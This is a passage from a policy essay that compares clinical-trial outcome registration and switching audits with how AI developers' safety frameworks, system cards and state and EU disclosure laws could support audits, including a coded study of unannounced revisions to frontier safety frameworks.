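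In *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, trials with a changed outcome were no more likely than other trials to report significant results, and may have been less likely (a ratio between 0.56 and 1.06). This seems to count against bias but does not rule it out, because researchers whose planned outcome succeeded have little reason to change it. Trials with changes may start with weaker results, and the changes may only partly close the gap. The estimate is based on only seven audits and 405 trials, too few to settle the question.

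### How much larger the reported effects are

Chen and colleagues also asked whether trials with changed primary outcomes report larger benefits. They could calculate an odds ratio for 338 of their trials, 100 with a change and 238 without. On average, the odds ratio in trials with a change was 0.84 times that in trials without (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96), which they describe as a 16% larger effect. If trials without a change had an average odds ratio of 0.80, those with a change would average about 0.67.

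This is often quoted as the size of the bias, but it compares different trials of different treatments, not the planned and published outcomes of the same trial. The two groups of trials also differed in other ways. For example, trials with changes were less often funded purely by industry, and more often either failed to analyse patients in the groups they were first assigned to or did not make clear whether they had. Adjusting for these and other characteristics left the ratio almost the same, at 0.81.

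In a different check, Chen and colleagues excluded trials with more than two treatment groups, and the ratio moved to 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.11. They write that their sensitivity analyses made no material difference, but this one removed most of the effect while keeping 264 of the 338 trials. The difference might be concentrated in trials with several groups because they allow more comparisons and so more chances to report selectively. Those trials may also differ in ways unrelated to selective reporting. The 16% is best treated as a correlation whose size depends heavily on which trials are included.

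Even modest bias in single trials can affect meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2022 article that adjusted meta-analyses for suspected selective reporting. The adjustment reduced the estimated treatment effect by at least 20% in nearly a quarter of them, and eight of the 42 that had been statistically significant no longer were. Such adjustments depend on assumptions about unreported results, so they indicate how large the problem could be but don't measure it directly.

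### Did registration reduce false positives?

If freedom to choose outcomes produces false positives, fewer trials should succeed when researchers must name their outcomes in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found such a drop among 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

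Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations for the drop in the success rate. Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods (60% and 64% of trials), so the later drugs did not face tougher competitors. Journals' preference for positive results would have raised the success rate. Of the 25 later trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin argue that if researchers had been free to make that measure primary, the success rate might have been about the same as before 2000.

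Those 12 trials are 48% of the group, close to the 49% calculated above, but the match may be a coincidence. Kaplan and Irvin do not say how many outcomes each trial measured. They also counted only benefits, and 13 independent outcomes would produce at least one false benefit by chance 28% of the time. Some of the benefits may also have been real. The 12 trials do show that researchers often had a more favorable result available.

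*15-Year-Old "Transparency" Effort Seems to Curb Dubious Biomedical Findings*, a *Nature* news article reprinted in *Scientific American*, reported reactions to Kaplan and Irvin's paper. The neurologist Steven Novella called the result encouraging but also a bit frightening, since it implied that at least half of older published trials could be false positives. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, asked whether the earlier positive results had held up in later research. Checking this would be a much more direct test, because Kaplan and Irvin did not compare the older papers with the trials' original plans and so could not show that anyone had switched outcomes.

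David Gordon of the NHLBI offered a different explanation. Death rates from heart disease were much higher in the 1970s, so the early trials may have made the easiest gains, leaving later researchers to improve on treatments that already worked well. Kaplan and Irvin accept that better background care could explain some of the trend. They add that the NHLBI became more involved in running its trials and that standards for reporting trials also tightened around 2000. They also acknowledge that they cannot establish from their study design that registration caused the change.

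The start dates in their own tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, some as early as 1991. Researchers in those 18 trials could not have registered outcomes there before starting, although the news article describes registration as a required step before data collection. Registering partway through a trial can still stop researchers from changing the outcome once they know the results, so registration may have had some effect. But only one of the 18 trials succeeded, and a registry that did not exist when researchers planned them is unlikely to be the main reason so few did.

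The kind of primary outcome also changed. By the descriptions in the tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only 4 of the 25 later ones used an outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often improve more easily than it can prevent deaths. This does not explain the drop in trials with a benefit, because among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, the number with a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. But a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials cannot show how much of the drop was due to registration.

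### Registered and unregistered trials from the same period

Other researchers have compared registered and unregistered trials from the same years, which removes most of the problem of medicine changing over time. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, used meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews, which collect the trials that address a particular medical question. They compared trials within each meta-analysis, so the treatments were similar. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits than those registered on time, but the result just missed statistical significance (ratio of odds ratios 0.81, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.02). The unregistered trials were also much smaller, with a median of 87 patients against 242 for those registered on time, and small trials often report larger effects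 anyway.

Studies comparing how often registered and unregistered trials report positive results have mostly found little difference. In *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016*, 67% of trials registered in advance had positive results, compared with 73% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, by Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, found little evidence of a difference among randomised trials published in December 2012. Dechartres and colleagues report that registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs were equally likely to favour the new drug in Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, although a later study in cardiology found fewer positive results among registered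 trials.

These comparisons are compatible with a modest benefit from registration or with none, and they suggest that registration alone is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one Kaplan and Irvin found. Registered trials might also look better even if registration had no effect, because careful researchers may be more likely both to register on time and to report honestly.

Registries are much more clearly useful for checking papers. Prieto and colleagues describe a review of 600 trials included in Cochrane reviews, in which researchers could find a registry record or protocol for only 123. They judged that 110 of these had no risk of bias from selective reporting of the primary outcome and only six had a high risk. This is more reassuring than what most audits find, perhaps because the researchers judged the risk of bias rather than counting every difference from the plan. They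 could not tell whether the primary outcome had changed in the other 477 trials, because they had no record or protocol to compare with the paper.

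## Which documents could serve as a registry for AI evaluations

COMPare's coders usually had a protocol or registry entry to check a paper against. AI developers do not have to enter their evaluations in any comparable registry, so an auditor would have to find the planned tests in documents that developers and governments wrote for other purposes.

### What a registry entry has to do

To support an audit like COMPare's, a plan has to meet six requirements:

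1. It dates from before the results, so nobody could have fitted it to them.
2. It is public, so people outside the organisation can do the check.
3. It is specific enough for a reader to notice a missing result. "Blood pressure at 12 months" passes, and "glycaemic control" does not.
4. Its earlier versions survive, so a later edit cannot erase the original plan.
5. Everyone has to file one. Otherwise a developer could avoid discrepancies by publishing no plan at all.
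6. An identifier ties it to one study. Each registered trial has a number, which authors print in their paper.

Many trial registry entries fall short of this too, but auditors still get useful results from the rest.

An auditor could use developers' own safety frameworks and system cards, as well as the pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Governments have since added legal duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has its AI Act and a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

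| Document | Dated before results | Public | Specific | Old versions kept | Required | Tied to one study or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registry entry, for comparison | If registered on time | Yes | Usually | Yes | By many journals and some laws | Yes, by number |
| Voluntary safety framework | Usually | Yes | Seldom | Depends on developer | No | No |
| White House and Seoul pledges | Yes | Yes | No | One fixed text each | No | No |
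| Framework under SB 53 or RAISE | Usually | Yes, with redactions | Developer decides | Not required | Large developers | No |
| Release-time report under SB 53 or RAISE | No | Summaries | Reports results, not plans | Not required | Large developers | To a model, but not an exact version |
| Framework under the EU Code | Usually | Summary at most | Partly | By the regulator | Signatories | No |
| Model Report under the EU Code | No | Summary at most | Reports results, not plans | By the regulator | Signatories | Yes |
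| Notification under the EU AI Act | Often | Name of model at most | No tests listed | By the regulator | Developers of the most capable models | Yes |
| Previous system card | Yes, for the next model | Yes | Often | Depends on developer | No | Only to the earlier model |

None of these documents meets all six requirements. The public plans are mostly too vague, and the more specific documents tend to appear after the tests or go only to regulators.

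### How precisely frameworks describe tests

A few promises in safety frameworks are as easy to check as a good registry entry. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that, under its August 2025 framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. If a system card omitted the MASK score or reported a higher rate of lying, any reader could see that this needed explaining. But METR quotes the same framework as describing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which makes it less clear whether the company has bound itself to anything.

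Other developers give numbers without naming a test. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) has a threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if, for example, it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". This defines the ability fairly well, but readers can't tell from it which result to look for in a system card. Gallagher quotes Google as promising new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and Google decides what is material.

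OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is loose about timing, saying that the risk assessment process "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". But it also says that covered models go through a set of evaluations before deployment, and that OpenAI has determined in advance which levels of performance would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. An auditor would want to see those levels. The risk tiers that OpenAI publishes describe abilities in words, without test names or scores, so the company may well have a pre-specified plan that outsiders cannot see.

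These examples are fairly typical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks do not usually set explicit quantitative thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that newer frameworks are more complete but sometimes still lack such thresholds. An auditor could still detect an omission if a framework named a test and promised to publish its result. The auditor would need a threshold only to check what the developer concluded from that result.

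An audit for missing results needs a promise to publish as well as a promise to test, because a developer that promised only the test could keep the result private without breaking its word. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, uses separate categories for promises about what a developer will evaluate, when, by what method, and what it will disclose. It also counts sentences with "may" or "could" as commitments, alongside those with "will" or "must". That makes sense for tracking changes in wording, but an audit has to separate them, because a developer that says it "may" run a test doesn't break a promise by not running it.

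A plan can name a test and still leave the scoring open. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, reports that when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during an evaluation of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But counting refusals as failures would give a lower score on the same test, so a full plan would have to fix the scoring rule, just as a trial's plan fixes the method of aggregation.

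Precise commitments can be hard to keep. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and had replaced some of the tasks specified in its policy. It extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. By July 2026, it had written that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. A developer can still name a test and declare any change, as trial researchers do, even though tests go out of date quickly as models improve. Anthropic's 2024 report did roughly that, and outsiders learned of a delay that a vaguer policy would not have exposed.

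### Choosing the version

COMPare used the last plan dated before a trial started. AI evaluations seldom have a published start date, so an auditor usually knows only when the developer released the model. That makes the first requirement harder to meet, because a framework that predates the release may still have been written after the results were in.

Anthropic put five versions of its RSP into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. If a developer released a model a week after such a revision, its testers might have used the old threshold, the new one or each for part of the work. An auditor could reasonably fall back on the latest version before the release, but a match with that version would not prove that the plan preceded the testing. Developers could remove this doubt by stating the testing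 dates and the framework version in each system card.

Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online, most of the recent ones with a marked-up comparison, which is about as good as a registry's archive. But in the policy it promises only to keep the current version on its website and to log the differences. A trial registry does not depend on the researchers' goodwill, because somebody else runs it. If a developer removes an old version, auditors have to rely on web archives, and if it changes a framework without saying so, they may not know to look for the change.

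### The 2023 and 2024 pledges

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House they would test their models before release and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Seoul promises as voluntary pledges by self-selected participants. Neither set of pledges lists specific tests.

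The Seoul pledges can still reveal that a company has not published a plan. By METR's count, 20 companies had signed them by December 2025, so at least eight signatories were not among the 12 companies with published frameworks. Anyone could check this from public documents, but a reader could not use the pledges to tell whether a published system card had left out a result.

### California and New York

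SB 53 comes closer to a registry because large developers have to publish both a plan and a report. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how they define and assess capability thresholds and how they use outside evaluators. Before or at the release of a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, they must also publish summaries of:

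- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under the framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to fulfil the framework

A system card can contain all of this. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes almost identical duties. In both states, the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither law would cover a dangerous model that took less computing to train.

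The law thus requires the publication that many frameworks do not promise. But developers have to summarise only the assessments they made under their own frameworks. A report that omitted a test named in the framework would have a visible gap, but almost any assessment would satisfy a promise only to assess biological risk by appropriate methods. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the California provision, but the Act's definitions do not explain how much detail is enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists the level of detail among the choices California makes in putting SB 53 into practice, and for an outcome audit it may matter more than any other choice on that list.

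Developers in both states may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A marked redaction is much better for an auditor than a silent omission because, like a declared change in a trial, it shows that something is missing and why. A summary, however, can leave out individual results without any such mark.

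The laws have weaker requirements for tracking versions. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither law requires it to keep the old version online. The report published at release must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not identify the exact version that testers examined.

New York will also have a register of large developers, who must file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no evaluations. Developers must separately send officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but New York exempts these summaries from its public records law. Outsiders may have neither a plan nor a report for a model that a company uses but does not release.

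### The European Union

Unlike the state laws, the EU's AI Act requires early notice that a particular model exists. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's criterion for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The usual criterion is training that uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can often predict this figure, so the notice may arrive before the main tests. The Commission is also supposed to publish a list of these models. Outsiders could learn from it that a safety report was due, but not which tests the report should contain.

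Developers who sign the Code of Practice write a framework, then a Model Report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards before putting it on the European market. They submit both to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most. The Code is stricter than the state laws on one point. In a rule quoted by METR, it requires signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Martino Lena objects that the Code still lets developers decide what is relevant to disclose and how to describe it.

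With both documents, the AI Office could carry out something like a COMPare audit, and since August 2026 it can also demand further documentation. But outsiders could not repeat the check, just as they could not when *Annals* relied on confidential protocols.

### When a developer has two frameworks

Anthropic has two public frameworks in force at once. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). The FCF would serve "as our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", Anthropic wrote, while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy. The two documents cover different dangers, according to a July 2026 summary by Anthropic:

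| Danger | RSP (voluntary) | FCF (legal compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not listed | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Not listed | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Yes |
| Misaligned AI, including sabotage | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research | Yes | Not listed |

Anthropic has put most of its detailed promises in the RSP, which covers planned protections, regular reports and outside review but is not the document Anthropic uses for legal compliance. Gallagher calls the FCF "significantly thinner" because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against it. Anthropic says it separated the two to keep the RSP focused on the most severe risks instead of expanding it to cover every legal duty.

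OpenAI has a similar arrangement, spread over three texts. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it wrote that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document is also the public summary of a longer framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. The texts do not always use the same labels. For example, the biology threshold called "High" in the Preparedness Framework is called "Tier 2" in the Frontier Governance Framework, with nearly the same wording.

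COMPare's rule of choosing by date does not help when both documents are current. Auditors would need both to cover cyberattacks and automated research, because the RSP has no plan for the first and the FCF has none for the second. Merging the two into one list would make it unclear whether a gap concerned a legal duty or a voluntary promise. It seems better to check the developer's reports against each document separately and give two results. Auditors should also decide how to use the documents before reading the reports, or they could pick whichever framework produced more discrepancies.

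The auditor would also need to look beyond the system card. Under the RSP, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluations and results for every publicly deployed model. It does not promise one with each release, although it will publish a separate analysis for a model it judges significantly more capable than earlier ones. A result missing from a system card in May might therefore be due in a Risk Report in August. COMPare's exemption for openly deferred results would be fair here, as long as the auditor checked the August report for the missing result.

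### The previous system card

A developer's previous system card is often the most specific public list of tests. If the card for one model reports scores on six biology tests and the card for its successor reports five, a reader can identify the missing test. Such comparisons are often possible, since six of the nine developers examined in *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) published safety comparisons between successive versions.

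However, the earlier card does not commit the developer to running the same tests again. Researchers who measured sleep quality in one antidepressant trial have no duty to measure it in the next, and no outcome audit would count its absence as a discrepancy. AI developers also have good reasons to retire tests, for example when every new model gets nearly full marks. If a test disappears between cards, that is a reason to ask the developer why it was dropped.

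Developers sometimes make real promises when they launch a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and cited this commitment, which went beyond what its RSP required at the time. An auditor working only from the RSP would not have known that a report was due. Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic rewrote the RSP and added rules for Risk Reports, so the auditor would then have to decide whether the launch promise still applied.

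### Linking the test to the model

A clinical trial's registration number links its plan to the resulting paper. AI developers have model names, but one name can cover several versions. Many developers offer fixed versions, called snapshots, through the API (the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model), along with names that point to whichever version is current. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the name "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models over 19 months and ten documented releases.

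Their study tested whether an outsider could trace a published safety evaluation to the model that customers were using. The nine developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
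| A public way to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can choose a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not identify which snapshot produced the results. None of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses.

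Anthropic was the partial exception, stating in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the scores for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to test the worst a model could do, since safeguards can hide an ability. An auditor should therefore require the developer to say which version produced each score, without requiring the tested and released versions to be identical.

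A single researcher did the scoring in this study, and a co-author checked the evidence. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* supports the same conclusion. It covers 13 providers (seven developers and six companies that host models) and found that none had public documents fully connecting an evaluation to the system in use. Its tests also showed that model behaviour could vary with the hosting service, language and date, although outsiders could not tell why.

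To find a missing result, an auditor has to know which release a promise covers and which report belongs to that release. The model's name is often enough for that, even if the auditor doesn't know exactly which version is being served. Similarly, trial registration does not guarantee that the pills in a pharmacy match the pills in the trial, and drug regulators check manufacturing separately. The served version matters more when a developer has promised to repeat its tests after an update, because outsiders first have to know that an update happened.

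This problem arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. That may be right, but outsiders could not confirm it without a public identifier, so they could not tell which evaluations covered the model people were using.

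Better identifiers are technically possible. Replicate, which hosts models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new code. Abraham and Bucknall point out that an evaluator who records the code can later confirm that the hosted version is the one they tested. A developer with a closed model could at least print the snapshot's name beside each result in the system card and state where it tested a different version.

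## Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

Trial registries keep the history of each entry, so an auditor can look up the plan as of any date. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, used these histories to study 1,746 published randomised trials that ended at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. In 393 of them (23%), researchers had changed the registered primary outcome after the trial began. In 131 trials, they changed it after publishing the results.

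The team also compared the registry with the published paper for a random sample of 292 trials. In 161 of these (55%), the researchers had changed the primary outcome after the trial started. An auditor who checked the paper against only the latest registry entry would have missed 41 of the 161, because in those trials the latest entry matched the paper. Most of the 41 involved small changes, such as a fuller description of the measurement, but in 13 of them the researchers had added, dropped, promoted or demoted a primary outcome. Only two of the 161 papers mentioned a change.

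Similarly, if a developer weakens a promise in its safety framework and then meets the weaker version, an auditor who has only the current text will find no discrepancy. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and noticed that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute then measured how many such changes developers had announced. A silent revision is a material change to a framework that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision.

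### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers that had published a framework, along with related documents and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these developers and compared each pair one commitment at a time, which produced 710 coded commitments.

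Each commitment received one of six codes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or relocated to another document or a non-binding section. A change counted as material if it altered at least one of these:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act or take part
- how strongly it binds the developer, for example "will" or "may"
- what the developer must disclose
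- what follows from a given result

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. It was partially announced if the account identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but left out the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. Four of the cases look like this:

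| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Developer's account | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Will not release a "high" risk model externally | May release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | "Do not release" changed to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discusses improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partially announced |
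| Google DeepMind | Threshold: a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | A model that "has been used" to speed it up substantially from "historical rates" | Capability levels "sharpened" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | Will "continue to enable external research and government access" | May use third-party evaluations at its discretion | None | Silent |

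Besides removing a number, DeepMind changed when the threshold applies. Taken literally, the later threshold covers a model only once someone has used it to speed up research this much, whereas the earlier one covered a model that could do so.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form, depending on how partial announcements count:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

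lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its RSP with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the old version and found that only nine had survived without a material change. Anthropic had weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four and added 26, for a total of 86 material changes. It announced 28 of these changes, partially announced 31 and did not announce the other 27.

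The strict rate is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

Anthropic did announce the change that drew the most attention. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. In version 3.0, it dropped that commitment and split the policy into steps it would take regardless of what competitors did and recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals.

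Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. It also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

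Outsiders disagreed about the rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund were at first mainly critical, but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow. They also note that the old policy had an escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

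An outcome audit would not have to settle this argument. Anthropic declared and explained the change, so under COMPare's rule it reported the change correctly. But Anthropic had earlier loosened a previous form of the same promise without announcing the change. In version 1.0, it committed to pausing or delaying new models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account.

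Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 also left out many smaller changes that an auditor would need to know about. The new version dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's commitments on security audits remained only in a looser form, in the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its announcement mentioned that document but did not connect it with the audit commitments. Under version 2.2, a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model, could trigger a full assessment. Version 3.0 removed this trigger, but Anthropic did not mention the removal when it announced the new schedule of Risk Reports. Williams and Freund noticed that the policy also no longer mentioned radiological and nuclear risks or cyber operations, and they found no explanation there.

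Auditors need to check a model against the version of the framework that was in force when the model was released. For example, under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer committed to writing the affirmative case. It did not mention this in the announcement post or in the note in its online version history. An auditor checking a model released in early February would therefore need to ask whether an affirmative case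 was due, but would not know to ask if they had only version 3.0.

### Results across developers

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision:

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
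| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | **392** | **64%** | **30%** |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. Its 88 material changes, including the replacement of its numerical honesty threshold, are not counted in these rates. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

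Developers declare changes more often than trial researchers do. They fully announced 36% of the material changes in the eight pairs of framework versions, while only about 1% of the trial papers with a changed primary outcome in the German sample disclosed a change. The units differ, since the first figure is a share of commitments and the second is a share of papers. But anyone can still find the trial changes in the registry, whereas a reader has to obtain and compare both versions of a framework to find what changed.

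Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. This count includes changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, and without those the share is 70%. More importantly, the 75% leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. Developers therefore usually weakened existing commitments when they changed them, but these counts can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a new duty to publish a report may not make up for a lost duty to pause.

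Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the figures were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. So developers mentioned the general area of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were less likely to make clear how a commitment had changed when they weakened it. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new measures.

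This difference is less certain than the overall rates. The significance test behind it (p = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement. Zhu warns about this problem when comparing types of account. The pattern appears in seven of the eight pairs, but four of those seven contain no more than four strengthenings each. In Anthropic's rewrite the rates were nearly equal, at 77% and 75%.

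### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the rows most likely to be wrong. Other Claude models repeated the coding as a check, but agreement between related models may partly reflect shared mistakes. Zhu was the only human coder, and had also written the rules and had a hypothesis to test. Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 42% of the changes in the eight pairs, so an independent human check would be especially useful. Zhu has released the texts and coding sheets needed for one.

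The models agreed closely on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but less closely on whether the developer had announced it. Two models that recoded a sample of 50 commitments scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu on this last question, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. People find this kind of judgement difficult too. When Holst and colleagues compared registry entries with papers, their reviewers initially scored 0.46 on a similar measure.

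Anthropic's promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances shows why coders disagree. The company removed the promise in version 3.0 of its safety framework without mentioning it specifically. Zhu first coded the removal as partially announced, then changed the code to announced because Anthropic had explained that it was giving up unilateral commitments of this kind. Both codes are defensible, but someone who read only the announcement would not learn that the promise had existed.

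The lenient rate depends heavily on such decisions. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is safer to quote, though it would also be a few points lower with the second coders' decisions.

Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text, much as COMPare's totals depended on counting each time point separately. If a developer announces a change to its safeguards in one general sentence, a coder who splits the safeguards into ten commitments will record more partial announcements than one who treats them as a single commitment. Zhu recalculated the rates by section of the framework, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, a test that favors developers. The strict rate fell to 49%, meaning that developers had not fully announced any change in about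 half of the revised sections, and the lenient rate fell to 20%.

### Files replaced under the same version number

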